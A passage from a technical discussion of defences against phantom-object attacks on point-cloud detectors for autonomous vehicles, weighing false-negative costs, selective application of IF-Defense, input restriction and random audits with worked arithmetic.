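- A scene check stops 90 of them.
- The check also makes the vehicles overlook a real pedestrian once per 5,000 hours, or 200 times.

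The check reduces total harm only if an average phantom attack is more than 200/90, or about 2.2 times, as harmful as an overlooked pedestrian. That is unlikely, since a phantom usually causes needless braking while an overlooked pedestrian may be killed. The check would need a much lower error rate, or a milder response than deleting the object. Under the same assumptions, a rate of one overlooked pedestrian per 100,000 hours would mean 10 cases, and the check would reduce total harm if a phantom attack were more than about a ninth as harmful as an overlooked pedestrian.

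*ATLAS* provides half the data for such a calculation by measuring how often phantoms succeed against undefended detectors. Getting the other half would require running a defence on the same sequences, with and without the attack, and counting the phantoms it stops and the real objects it loses.

### Changing the terms of the trade-off

A defender can also reduce the clean loss by applying a defence only to suspicious inputs. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked clouds and 5% of clean ones, and the system applies IF-Defense only to the flagged clouds. If the defence affects accuracy on flagged clouds as much as on the rest, the clean loss on PointNet falls from 37.1 to about 1.9 percentage points, and the gain on attacked clouds falls from 43.9 to 39.5. The break-even share of attacked clouds drops from 46% to about 4.5%. In practice, the detector may flag mainly sparse or unusual objects,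 which the repair could damage more than average, and an informed attacker would also try to fool the detector.

Other measures reduce the share of inputs that are attacked, rather than changing how the network handles them. Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can submit inputs and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. This suits an online service better than a car, which cannot control what light reaches its sensor. For a car, a sensor that is harder to spoof has a similar effect.

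Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacked. If an audit of n random inputs finds no attack, that share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. About 190 clean results would suggest that SOR on PointNet isn't worthwhile when all errors count equally. Showing that fewer than one input in a million is attacked would take about three million clean results. Auditors must also be able to recognise an attack, which is difficult if the injected points look like a real car.
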